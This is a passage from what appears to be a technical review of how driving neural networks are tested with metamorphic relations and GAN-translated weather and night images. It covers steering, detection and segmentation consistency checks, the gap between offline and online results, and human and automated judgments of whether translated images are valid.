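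A careful driver also slows down in snow, which reduces the cornering force and so removes much of the need for extra steering. The Udacity models can't slow the car, so one that steered identically in sunshine and in a snowstorm would pass DeepRoad's test even if the car were going dangerously fast.

### Relations that expect a change

A metamorphic relation can also require the output to change. Deng and colleagues built a framework called rule-based metamorphic testing (RMT), in which a tester writes a rule in plain English, such as "If the driving time changes into night, then the ego-vehicle should slow down". The ego-vehicle is the car under test.

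A parser splits the rule into its two halves. From the first, it extracts what to add, remove or replace in the image, and selects a tool that can do this. It turns the second into a formula that relates x1, the prediction for the source image, to x2, the prediction for the changed one:

- "slow down" becomes x1 > x2
- "slow down at least 30%" becomes (x1 − x2)/x1 ≥ 0.3
- "keep the same" becomes |x1 − x2| ≤ δ

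Deng and colleagues tried seven rules with RMT. For rules about pedestrians and signs, RMT pastes a pedestrian or sign into the frame. To remove lane lines or replace buildings, it edits a map that labels every pixel by type of object, and a GAN called Pix2pixHD draws a new frame from the map. To create night scenes, it uses a version of UNIT, DeepRoad's translator, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K.

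They trained three network designs on A2D2, a dataset of 41,227 road images with recorded speeds and steering angles, and kept 942 images for testing. Epoch comes from the Udacity competition, and VGG16 and ResNet101 are image classifiers that they adapted to output a number. Each design had one version for speed and one for steering. The table shows the share of image pairs that violated each rule.

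| Change to the image | Expected response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 55% | 9% | 13% |
| Speed limit sign at the roadside | Slow down | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down at least 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside, then closer | Slow down, then more | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Lane lines removed | Same steering | 0% | 16% | 0% |
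| Buildings replaced with trees | Same steering | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| Day changed to night | Slow down | 93% | 29% | 24% |

Epoch does very well on the rules that require the same steering and very badly on those that require a lower speed. One would expect this from networks whose output barely depends on the image, and Deng and colleagues suspect that Epoch's simple design makes its predictions conservative. A test like DeepRoad's would have shown only the good steering results.

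Relations that require a change still need a threshold. The basic rule for night counts any decrease in speed, so a model whose speed changed at random would pass about half the time. Epoch's 93 percent violation rate means it almost always predicted the same speed or a higher one in the dark. If the speed must drop by at least 10 percent, the violation rate is 27 percent for ResNet101 and 69 percent for VGG16. If it must drop by at least 30 percent, the rates are 62 and 92 percent. The rule is based on a German driving handbook that tells drivers to slow down at night, but the passage Deng and colleagues quote doesn't specify by how much.

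The steering rules allow a change of at most 1.39 degrees, about half the models' average steering error of 2.65 to 2.73 degrees. The triangle inequality therefore guarantees very little. A model that is 3 degrees off on the source image could break the rule by moving 2 degrees towards the correct angle on the changed image.

Deng and colleagues also tested the relation that steering should stay the same in rain, with three ways of making it. These are the violations among 942 images:

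| Source of the rain | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn rain, as in DeepTest | 2 | 501 | 0 |
| DeepRoad's translator | 11 | 541 | 1 |
| UGATIT, a different translation GAN | 20 | 546 | 2 |

The paper attributes the extra violations in the last row to a more advanced image generator, but the choice of driving model matters far more. VGG16 breaks the rule on over half of the images with any kind of rain, while ResNet101 almost never does. The two have nearly the same average steering error, which is good evidence that consistency tests reveal differences that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

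It is less clear whether the violations are faults. Deng and colleagues showed about 60 people with driving experience a sample of VGG16's predictions and asked them to rate how reasonable each was on a scale from 1 to 7. For most rules, the predictions that broke the rule had a median rating of 6, so drivers found them reasonable. The average was 5 for night and 4, the neutral point, for buildings replaced with trees. They note that the sample contained few violations of some rules, only about 5 percent for those about pedestrians. They still conclude that the violations are probably real errors, but these ratings don't support that conclusion.

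### Whether a wrong frame leads to a driving failure

A single-frame test finds wrong predictions, but a developer wants to know whether the car would leave the road. To see whether the two are linked, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models and saved each one at several stages of training. The models differed in design, training method, and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. Every saved version attempted 25 trips to a set destination in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and also predicted steering angles for stored images from an expert's drives.

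They then correlated the share of completed trips with the error on the stored images in a town and weather that the models had not trained on, leaving out the half of the models with the largest errors. The first three rows of the table use squared error and vary the stored images. The other rows use only the forward camera and vary the measure of error.

| Stored images | Measure of error | Strength of correlation |
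|---|---|---|
| Forward camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with disturbances to the expert's steering | Squared error | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two side cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Forward camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Forward camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Forward camera | Error relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.39 means squared error accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in completed trips. Codevilla and colleagues describe two models with similar errors, one of which crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

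The side cameras probably help because they show the road at an angle, much as the forward camera would record it if the car had drifted off course. A model has to recover from such positions, but recordings of normal expert driving contain few of them. DeepRoad and TACTIC translate only forward views recorded while a human was driving well, which is the least informative setup in the table. A tester whose recordings include side cameras could translate those views too.

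Codevilla and colleagues measured how far a model's steering was from the expert's, not how much it changed between a source image and its translation. Their correlations therefore don't apply directly to counts of inconsistencies. Those counts could be a worse guide to driving than errors against the expert, because a model can be consistently wrong. They could also be a better guide, if sensitivity to weather causes crashes.

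Ul Haq and colleagues asked a similar question about Autumn and Chauffeur, two of the models that DeepRoad tested. They first checked whether images from their simulator, PreScan, could replace real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of the Udacity recording with similar steering. The average prediction errors on the simulated and real images differed by no more than 2.5 degrees in 97 percent of the pairs for Autumn and 69 percent for Chauffeur.

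They then generated 50 random scenarios, in weather that could include rain, snow and fog, and tested each model offline and online. In the offline test, the model predicted steering angles for stored images and passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, it steered a simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
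|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 22 | 17 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

Autumn passed 26 scenarios offline but failed 22 of them when it had to drive. In one example, its error on stored images was always below 1 degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate. At 72 kilometres per hour, a constant, uncorrected error of 1 degree at the front wheels would move a car about 1.25 metres sideways in one second. A test with an error bound of 10 degrees would never detect such a fault.

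Every scenario with a large average error offline also led to a failure online, which supports the idea that large deviations are dangerous. Autumn's results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because it failed 46 of the 50 scenarios online. Even if the two tests were unrelated, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all four scenarios it drove safely online also passed offline. For Chauffeur, which drove nine safely, the chance would be about 0.1 percent, so its results are much stronger evidence of a link.

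The large errors here were averages over whole scenarios, whereas DeepRoad counts individual frames, each lasting a twentieth of a second. A run of deviations in the same direction is more worrying than a single one. Codevilla and colleagues reasoned the same way, but adding up errors over several frames did not improve their correlation. We don't know of any direct test of how many consecutive inconsistencies would push a car out of its lane.

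In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which offline and simulated tests reliably agree. Developers could then save time by simulating only the other scenarios. The researchers added a third Udacity model, Komanda, and ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. No condition predicted agreement with a probability above 71 percent, so they concluded that offline results can't generally replace simulated drives.

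### The same steering for different reasons

A model can also pass a weather test for the wrong reason. It might follow the edge of the road in sunshine and a row of trees in snow, and produce the same steering angle in both. It would then steer incorrectly on a snowy road without trees.

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) studied how often similar outputs come from different evidence. They took 96 real street photographs from the KITTI dataset and used ten image generators to make synthetic versions of each. The generators were diffusion models that imitate the look of Virtual KITTI, a computer-drawn copy of the same streets, so the experiment didn't involve weather or GANs. Three networks processed the real and synthetic images, one predicting steering, one marking the drivable area and one marking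 lane lines.

To locate the evidence, Safaei and colleagues searched for a small change to each image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change form a map of what the output depends on. They averaged each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and measured the gap between the real image's map, m_r, and the synthetic image's map, m_s:

D = (1/256) Σ (m_r − m_s)²

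If similar outputs usually came from similar evidence, agreement between outputs would have a strong negative correlation with D, the gap in the evidence. The rank correlations were −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and 0.22 for steering, so closer agreement in steering went with a slightly larger gap. On 60 further pairs from other streets, all three correlations were close to zero.

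A weak correlation could mean that D is a poor measure, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case with a known answer. They added a small patch to a corner of the image, then trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the patch's brightness and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 frames, both copies agreed equally well with the original network's steering. But D was 2.1 times as large for the copy that relied on the patch, and that copy's map was concentrated on the patch. D can therefore detect a difference that does not appear in the steering angles.

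The measure of agreement in evidence is not precise enough to judge individual generators. When Safaei and colleagues located the evidence with a second method, the two methods' results for steering correlated at only 0.13. With both methods, they still found little connection between agreement in output and agreement in evidence. The study covers only a few streets. Three of the ten generators produced badly distorted images, but leaving those out did not change the main finding.

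For weather tests, this suggests that an unchanged steering angle is weak evidence that the model still follows the road. Baresi and colleagues argue that a well-trained lane-keeping model should rely on the road and not on the background. A tester can check this without evidence maps by changing only the background, as RMT does when it replaces buildings with trees. VGG16 failed that test on 42 percent of the images. Some of those failures could come from Pix2pixHD redrawing the whole frame, but it also redraws the frames without lane lines, and VGG16 failed on only 16 percent of those. The change from buildings to trees therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, which suggests that VGG16 was steering partly by the buildings.

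## Applying the check to object detection and segmentation

A steering model returns one angle per frame, so the check only has to subtract one angle from another. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. A segmentation network returns a map that gives every pixel a class. The output should still stay about the same when the weather changes, but the tester has to define "about the same" for boxes and maps. The translator's mistakes also matter more, because adding or removing a car changes what a detector should report.

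### Comparing boxes and label maps

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes A and B is intersection over union:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If a box 100 pixels wide and 60 pixels high shifts 10 pixels sideways, its IoU with the old position is 5,400 / 6,600, or 0.82.

The tester first has to decide which box in the translated image belongs to which box in the source image. A simple procedure takes the two boxes of the same class with the highest IoU, sets them aside as a match, and repeats this until no remaining pair reaches a threshold such as 0.5. Three kinds of inconsistency can then occur:

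- A lost object is a box in the source image without a match.
- An added object is a box in the translated image without a match.
- A moved object is a matched pair whose IoU falls below a second, stricter limit, such as 0.7.

The thresholds affect the counts much as the error bound does for steering. A sideways shift of 4 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.92 for a box 100 pixels wide but to 0.43 for a box 10 pixels wide, so the check would record a car in the smaller box as one lost object and one added object. Similarly, if the detector reports only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, the check would record a car as lost when its score drops from 0.51 to 0.49.

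For label maps, the tester calculates an IoU for each class:

IoU_c = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP normally counts the pixels that the network correctly assigns to class c, FP the pixels it wrongly assigns to that class, and FN the pixels of that class it misses. In a consistency check, the prediction for the source image replaces the true map, so TP counts the pixels labeled c in both predictions. The mean IoU is the average over the classes. Measuring the share of matching pixels instead would be much more lenient. If cars cover 2 percent of a frame and the network misses all of them in the translated image, the two maps can still agree on 98 percent of the pixels, even though the IoU for cars is zero.

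Many driving datasets come with boxes drawn by people, and a tester can compare the predictions on the translated image with those boxes instead of with the predictions on the source image. Errors on the source image then can't cause false alarms, but the comparison is still valid only if the boxes are correct for the translated image. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, it averages precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) over different levels of recall (the share of real objects found), then averages the results over the classes.

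### Three cars in fog

Suppose a detector finds three cars in a sunny frame, 10, 40 and 120 metres ahead. A translator redraws the frame in fog, and the detector now finds only the first two. The nearest box has barely changed. The second has shrunk from 40 by 30 pixels to 32 by 24, inside its old outline, so its IoU with the original box is 0.64 and it counts as moved. A relation requiring equal output would give two inconsistencies, the moved second box and the missing third car.

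However, the detector may be right to miss the third car. In uniform fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β measures the fog's density. If β is 0.04 per metre, the first car keeps 67 percent of its contrast, the second 20 percent and the third 0.8 percent. If the third car differed from its background by 100 of 256 brightness levels in sunshine, the difference in fog would be less than one level. A detector that still found the car in the translated image might be responding to a trace left by the translator that would not be present in real fog.

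A better relation would allow the detector to miss objects hidden by the fog but require it to find the visible ones. The tester would then need to know which cars are still visible. A tester can work this out when a program draws the fog from a known β and known distances, but a GAN supplies neither. The tester could instead ignore lost boxes below a certain height in pixels. This would allow the detector to miss the third car, but it would also pass a detector that misses distant cars in thin fog.

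### Cars that the translator erases or invents

Now suppose the fog is thin, but the translator has painted empty road where the third car was. The detector reports two cars, which is correct for the image it received. The check records a lost object, just as it would if the car were visible and the detector had missed it. It would also record a lost object if there had never been a third car and the detector had wrongly reported one in the sunny frame.

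Objects detected only in the translated image are just as ambiguous. The detector may have mistaken a bush for a car, the translator may have added a car, or the detector may have found a real car that it had missed in the sunny original. Someone has to look at both images to tell these cases apart.

Small objects seem especially likely to disappear in translation. Attaoui and colleagues added a GAN to DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar images where a network gets only one right. They noticed that distant cars disappeared from the images, and attributed this to the lack of cars only a few pixels in size in the GAN's training set.

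At night, the more obvious problem is that translators add objects to the scene. Li, Tan and Tan (2026) show in *Bridging Day and Night* that existing translators, including diffusion models, produce false headlights, taillights and traffic signals. They attribute this to discriminators that assess overall style and so reward lights as a typical feature of night photographs. If a detector reports a car behind a false pair of taillights, the detection may be reasonable given the image, but the check counts the car as an added object.

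Their remedy also has the discriminator label the pixels of the translated image by type of object. Training penalises the translator wherever the discriminator finds a car or traffic light outside the boxes that people drew on the daytime image. They report that, on BDD100K, this improved mAP by 15.5 percent when adapting a detector from day to night, and by 31.7 percent for classes such as traffic lights.

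A tester could use the same labelling network to discard frames containing objects the translator added. Unlike a plain consistency check, this filter would need annotated source images. It would also miss a car that the translator had erased, because it checks for objects only outside the annotated boxes.

### Rain from physics and rain from a GAN

*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) has the most detailed comparison of detectors in different kinds of artificial rain. The team made the rain in three ways.

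- The physics-based method estimates the depth of every pixel, fades the scene accordingly, and adds streaks from a simulation of falling drops.
- The learned method is a CycleGAN trained on 19,685 clear and 5,419 rainy frames from the driving dataset nuScenes.
- The combined method applies the CycleGAN first and then adds the physics-based rain.

The physics-based method supplies the information that was missing in the fog example. In its formula, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

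e^(−0.312 R^0.67 d)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d the distance, which has to be in kilometres for the values to make sense. At 100 millimetres per hour, a car 100 metres away keeps about half its light and a car 10 metres away keeps 93 percent. But this method leaves the road looking dry. The CycleGAN makes it look wet and darkens the sky, but a tester can't set the amount of rain.

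When Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate how realistic the rain looked on a scale from 0 to 1, CycleGAN rain scored 0.68, above combined rain (0.52) and physics-based rain (0.44) but below real photographs (0.77). Yet one CycleGAN image shows the reflection of a pole in the middle of the street where there is no pole. The CycleGAN also blurred whole images, whereas real rain blurs only distant objects. Tremblay and colleagues attribute the blur to drops on the lens in the rainy training images.

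They then ran the YOLOv2 detector on the images and compared its output with the human-drawn boxes. CycleGAN rain lowered its score about as much as physics-based rain at 100 millimetres per hour. They also fine-tuned the detector on artificial rain and tested it again. For the two artificial conditions in the table, they used the same type of rain for fine-tuning and testing.

| Test images | mAP before fine-tuning | mAP after fine-tuning |
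|---|---|---|
| Physics-based rain, 200 mm/h | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| Combined rain, 100 mm/h | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Real rain, after physics-based training | 16.3% | 19.7% |
| Real rain, after CycleGAN training | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| Real rain, after combined training | 16.3% | 19.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the detector scored 34.6 percent on the clear frames used for the artificial rain and 32.5 percent on those compared with real rain. Real rain halved its score. Elsewhere the paper gives 24.7 percent for clear weather and 11.1 percent for real rain, a similar relative drop. Combined rain cut the score by 78 percent, so that test was considerably harsher than the real rain in nuScenes, where drops sit on the lens but no falling rain is visible.

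Fine-tuning the detector on combined rain added 14.2 points on combined rain but only 3.4 on real rain. Fine-tuning on physics-based rain added 10.6 points on physics-based rain and 3.4 on real rain. Much of what the detector learned therefore seems to have been specific to the artificial images. If so, some of its original errors on them probably resulted from how the rain was made and would not occur in real rain. The comparison is rough because the real images show different streets and nobody measured how hard it was raining.

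A drop in mAP also includes objects missed because the weather hid them, as in the fog example. Tremblay and colleagues note that distant objects are more likely to vanish behind heavy rain, as they do in real life, but their scores don't separate these objects from ones the detector should have found.

Physics-based rain lowered the scores of segmentation networks on Cityscapes by roughly 60 percent and those of detectors on KITTI by roughly 15 percent. It also changed how the six segmentation networks ranked. ESPNet was among the best three in clear weather, but lost 85 percent of its score at 200 millimetres per hour and came last.

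Tremblay and colleagues didn't test segmentation on CycleGAN rain because nuScenes has no pixel labels. They could have used a consistency check, which compares two predicted maps and needs no labels.

### Few tests use learned weather

Other tests of this kind are scarce. One is Attaoui and colleagues' trial of TACTIC on Cityscapes, but besides the missing cars in rain and daytime snow, it lacks a baseline. The segmentation network reached a median IoU for cars of 90 percent on 220 translated night images, and its average over all 500 validation images was 71 percent. Attaoui and colleagues don't give its score on the same 220 images before translation, so we can't tell whether the translation to night made the cars harder to find.

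Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, did not test learned translation. In their literature review, they found 38 ways of altering an image, including CycleGAN translation and style transfer, which redraws an image in an artistic style. They tested 32 of these on a lane-keeping system and on SegFormer, a segmentation network, and found that all 32 exposed failures.

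The benchmark excludes CycleGAN because the model works only on images like those it was trained on, and style transfer because the technique exaggerates textures and shifts colours. Its fog and snow are programmed effects, so it can't show whether testing with GAN-made weather reveals different faults from testing with a simple filter.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also had to decide how strong an effect could be before the test became unfair. They increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step. This limit is sensible for an image as a whole, but a distant car can become invisible long before the road does.

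### Translated images as training data

Most studies that combine detectors with translated weather use the images for training. A developer translates annotated daytime images into night, keeps the bounding boxes, trains a detector on them and tests it on real night images. *Seeing Objects in dark with Continual Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes this use of UNIT, MUNIT and similar translators as "quite popular". Translation errors affect training too, but one bad image among thousands has little effect, whereas a consistency test would count it as a fault in the detector.

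In *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019), a detector trained only on night images generated by CycleGAN reached an average mAP of 84.7 percent, 10.5 percent higher than one trained on the daytime images. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also used CycleGAN's night images for training, and warns that unnatural textures in them can limit the detector's final accuracy.

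In *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues trained AttGAN, a network with an adjustable setting between day and night, on pictures of cars and traffic signs cropped from BDD100K. They published the translated pictures as a dataset called BDD++, which they offer for both training and testing, but they report no results for any detector.

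Mușat, Fursa and colleagues (2021) went further in *Multi-weather city* and checked the effect on images of real weather from several datasets. They used CycleGANs to turn overcast Cityscapes images into night, wet and snowy ones, and a second type of GAN to add drops on the lens, producing seven new versions of each image. They then fine-tuned Mask R-CNN, a network that both detects and outlines objects, on either one version or all seven. The table gives its average precision on real images, for detection on BDD100K and Mapillary and for segmentation on ACDC.

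| Real test images | Overcast training only | Matching translated condition | All seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, night | 20.6% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| BDD100K, snow | 25.0% | 25.1% | 36.6% |
| Mapillary, snow | 11.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| ACDC, night | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| ACDC, snow | 9.3% | 6.0% | 12.1% |

Training on translated snow alone made the network worse on real snow in two of the three datasets. The translator had learned snow from only one dataset, Oxford RobotCar, and Mușat and colleagues suggest that the translated conditions didn't match the real ones. For testers, this means a detector's errors in one translator's snow may be a poor guide to its errors in snow elsewhere.

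Training on all seven versions helped in every row of the table, although the result for ACDC at night remained very poor. It also raised the detection score on ordinary overcast images from 31.8 to 35.2 percent, so some of the improvement probably came from more varied training rather than accurate weather. The BDD100K results are uncertain because they rest on only 46 night images and 63 snowy ones.

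Translation can also run in the other direction, while the detector is in use. *Let There be Light* (2021) converts night images from traffic cameras into daytime ones, so that a detector trained on daytime images can process them.

### Translating simulator images: DESIGNATE and ORBIT

Attaoui and colleagues describe changing the weather in real images as "a different objective" from that of DESIGNATE, their tool for making simulated streets look real. DESIGNATE is still relevant to the problem of missing cars, because a simulator records where every object is.

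1. The simulator AirSim places a car on a virtual street and produces a label map of the view ahead.
2. Pix2PixHD, trained on Cityscapes photographs and their label maps, draws a realistic street from the map.
3. The segmentation network processes this image, and the tool compares its output with the simulator's map.
4. A genetic algorithm changes the car's position and direction to find images that the network labels badly and that differ from those already found.

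The median IoU for cars was 0.77 on DESIGNATE's images, compared with 0.85 for randomly chosen positions. On a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network didn't label a single car pixel correctly. Under DESIGNATE's validity rule, the score can't drop by more than 0.1 when the GAN redraws an image, so the network must have scored at most 0.1 on the simulated versions of those images. The cars were therefore already hard to find before the GAN redrew them, although the GAN may then have erased some of them as well.

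Many simulators don't produce label maps. For these, Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, developed ORBIT, a successor to DESIGNATE. It uses CycleGAN to make the simulator's images realistic, and replaces the comparison with a true map by one of four signs of trouble:

- The network labels an image differently after the tool flips it.
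- Added noise changes the labels.
- The network's internal activations differ from those it had in training.
- Its predictions vary when the tool randomly switches off some of its units.

In the flipping check, the label map should flip along with the image. Flipping moves the pixels without redrawing them, so the check doesn't depend on an image translator to preserve every object between the two images.

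Attaoui and Pastore tested ORBIT on a network that labels rocks, sand and soil in images of Mars. Flipping worked best of the four. Retraining on the images found with flipping improved the network as much as retraining on DESIGNATE's images, even though ORBIT searched without true label maps.

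## Measuring whether translated images are realistic and valid

An inconsistency counts against a driving model only if the translated image is a fair test. There are three separate things to check:

- Realism: could the image pass for a photograph?
- Condition: does it show the weather or lighting that the tester asked for?
- Label preservation: is the correct output for the source image still correct for the translated one?

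Suppose a translator turns a sunny frame of a road bending left into a convincing picture of a straight road in snow. The steering angle recorded for the sunny frame is now wrong, so the test records a fault when a model correctly drives straight ahead. DeepTest's fog filter has the opposite weakness, because its images look artificial but keep every lane marking in place. An image can also look real and keep a correct label but fail to show the intended weather. For example, if a translator trained to add rain turns the sky grey but leaves the road dry, passing the test is not evidence that a model can handle rain.

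People can judge from a translated image alone whether it looks realistic and shows the intended weather or lighting. To judge whether the original label still applies, they have to compare the translated image with its source, and in a steering test they may have to notice that the edge of the road has moved by a few pixels. Most studies have had people judge realism.

### What people thought of the images

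Zhang and colleagues left readers to judge how realistic DeepRoad's images were. They wrote that the translations kept the shapes of trees and roads, but they didn't measure this.

For TACTIC, Li and colleagues ran an online survey with 34 participants, 22 students and 12 people from industry. Everyone saw the same 80 pairs of images, each with one synthetic image and one real one. The synthetic images came from TACTIC, DeepRoad, DeepTest and the simulator PreScan, 20 from each. Participants could answer that one image was more realistic, that both were realistic, or that neither was.

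Participants couldn't tell the synthetic image from the real one in 44 percent of pairs for TACTIC and 41 percent for DeepRoad, which both use GANs. They found the real image more realistic in 94 percent of pairs for DeepTest, which filters images, and 86 percent for PreScan, which simulates them. The two sets of percentages measure different things, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but the GAN images clearly looked far more real than the filtered or simulated ones.

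The difference between TACTIC and DeepRoad is too small to matter. Each method received 680 answers about just 20 images, so the difference of 3 percentage points is about 20 answers. A different set of 20 images could easily have reversed the order.

The survey also tested whether participants could recognise the intended condition. They saw the 80 synthetic images again and chose between rain, sunshine, night, fog, snow by day, snow at night and "image unrealistic" for each. They recognised the intended condition more often in TACTIC's and DeepRoad's images than in the other two sets. This check is useful because a translator that was meant to add rain but produced attractive images of dry roads would fail it.

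The survey had no question about whether the road, the lanes or the other cars had stayed in place, so a participant may have called a snowy street realistic even though it bent differently from the original. The survey also used only a few scenes. Attaoui and colleagues later found that TACTIC's rain and daytime snow left no recognisable cars in photographs of German streets.

Deng and colleagues ran a larger survey of the images made by RMT, their tool for testing driving models against written rules. They sampled 345 pairs of source and changed images and divided them into 15 groups, aiming for eight raters per group. They recruited 64 workers through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and discarded the answers of the three who had driven for less than a year. The workers rated the model's predictions and also rated how real each changed image looked, from 1 ("pretty unreal")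 to 7 ("pretty real").

| Change to the image | How RMT made it | Average realism |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or sign added | Pasted into the photograph | About 6 |
| Lane lines removed | Pix2pixHD redrew the frame | Above 5 |
| Buildings replaced with trees | Pix2pixHD redrew the frame | About 4.7 |
| Day changed to night | UNIT translated the frame | Above 5 |

Only the last row concerns translated weather or lighting. The pasted images probably scored highest because nearly all of each was still the original photograph. Pix2pixHD's scores may be inflated, since Deng and colleagues trained it on the same test images it later redrew. They did this to make the new images resemble the old ones.

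A score above 5 is also hard to interpret without ratings of real images for comparison. The workers saw the real source images but didn't rate them, so we don't know whether an ordinary photograph would have scored 7 or 5.5. Tremblay and colleagues avoided this problem by including real photographs in their rain survey, where they scored only 0.77 out of 1.

The raters often disagreed as well. Deng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.48 for realism and 0.37 for the predictions. They call the ratings "fairly consistent" because they accepted any value above 0, but Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

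RMT also checks the condition automatically, by discarding a translated image if its pixels differ too little from the source, on the assumption that the source probably already showed night or rain. This can catch a translator that leaves images unchanged, but not one that displaces the road, because that changes the image even more than a good translation does. The filter seems to have removed nothing in the night experiment, since all 942 test images produced a pair.

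### Recognisable images with the wrong label

The clearest measurements of label preservation come from research outside driving. Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested five programs that create images to make a classifier fail, in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

- DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of an existing image.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal codes of a generative network, which then draws a new image.
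- DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the control points of the lines, and converts it back.

Each program produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, starting from images of the digit 5. Every program except DeepJanus also produced 20 pictures based on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, starting from images of pizza. The researchers left DeepJanus out of this third set because they found no workable way to describe complex photographs with lines.

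Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the right domain, such as one of the ten digits, so an image that started as a 5 and now clearly shows a 1 is valid. They measure label preservation separately, and only for the valid images. They recruited 220 assessors, had two of them examine each image, and left out images on which the two disagreed about validity.

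| Program | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

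On average across the programs, human assessors judged 4 percent of the digits, 19 percent of the house numbers and about 12 percent of the ImageNet pictures to be invalid. The true shares of unclear images may be higher, because the assessors disagreed on roughly a quarter of the house numbers and these figures exclude those images.

A generated image can be valid without preserving its label. People recognised a digit in 90 percent of Sinvad's house-number images, but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5. In one example, the assessors saw a 1. If the classifier also labelled it a 1, Sinvad would have wrongly reported an error.

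The percentages are low partly because of how the programs choose images. They keep an image only if the classifier no longer gives the original answer, and turning the 5 into another digit is a sure way to change that answer. Images whose correct label has changed are therefore more common among the reported errors than among all the images a generator can produce.

Weather tests have the same problem. Suppose a translator moves the road in 5 of 100 frames, and the driving model exceeds the error bound on all 5 because it correctly follows the new road. If the model also makes real errors on 10 of the other 95 frames, the test reports 15 inconsistencies, a third of them false. Checking randomly chosen frames would show that 95 percent of the translations were sound. To learn how many reported faults are real, a tester has to inspect a sample of the inconsistencies, not of all the images.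 This matters more with TACTIC, because its search favours styles with large changes in steering.

Like TACTIC, Sinvad randomly changes the latent code of a generative network and selects for changes that shift the tested model's output. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the network's internal values within the range observed in training. TACTIC has no such limit on its style codes either. Adding one would be a sensible precaution but might not be enough, since Feature Perturbations has the limit and still kept the label on only about half of the digits and house numbers.

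The 9 percent is nevertheless a poor estimate for driving images, because the study contains no road images. Sinvad's codes also determine which digit appears, whereas MUNIT's style code is supposed to leave the content of the scene unchanged, and DeepRoad doesn't search for bad translations. Riccio and Tonella suggest that researchers could repeat the study for steering by using an error threshold to define a failure, but the images would be harder for people to judge. Almost anyone can tell a 5 from a 1, but few people could look at two photographs and say that one road needs 3 degrees of steering and the other 6.

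### Automated validators

A TACTIC run produces too many images to inspect by hand, so testers would like a program to reject the bad ones. Riccio and Tonella compared their assessors with two such programs, SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues designed to predict driving failures, and DAIV. Both programs train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images and reject any image that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

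For SelfOracle, Riccio and Tonella chose a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. DAIV also needs a set of images that clearly don't belong, and uses the threshold that best separates them from ordinary ones. For the house numbers, these were photographs of animals and vehicles.

The validators accepted 84 percent of all images and agreed with people 78 percent of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with people about 88 percent of the time by the same averaging. Adding up their counts for all three sets gives a less favourable picture:

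| Human verdict | Images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 95 | 40 | 29 |
| Valid | 819 | 216 | 107 |

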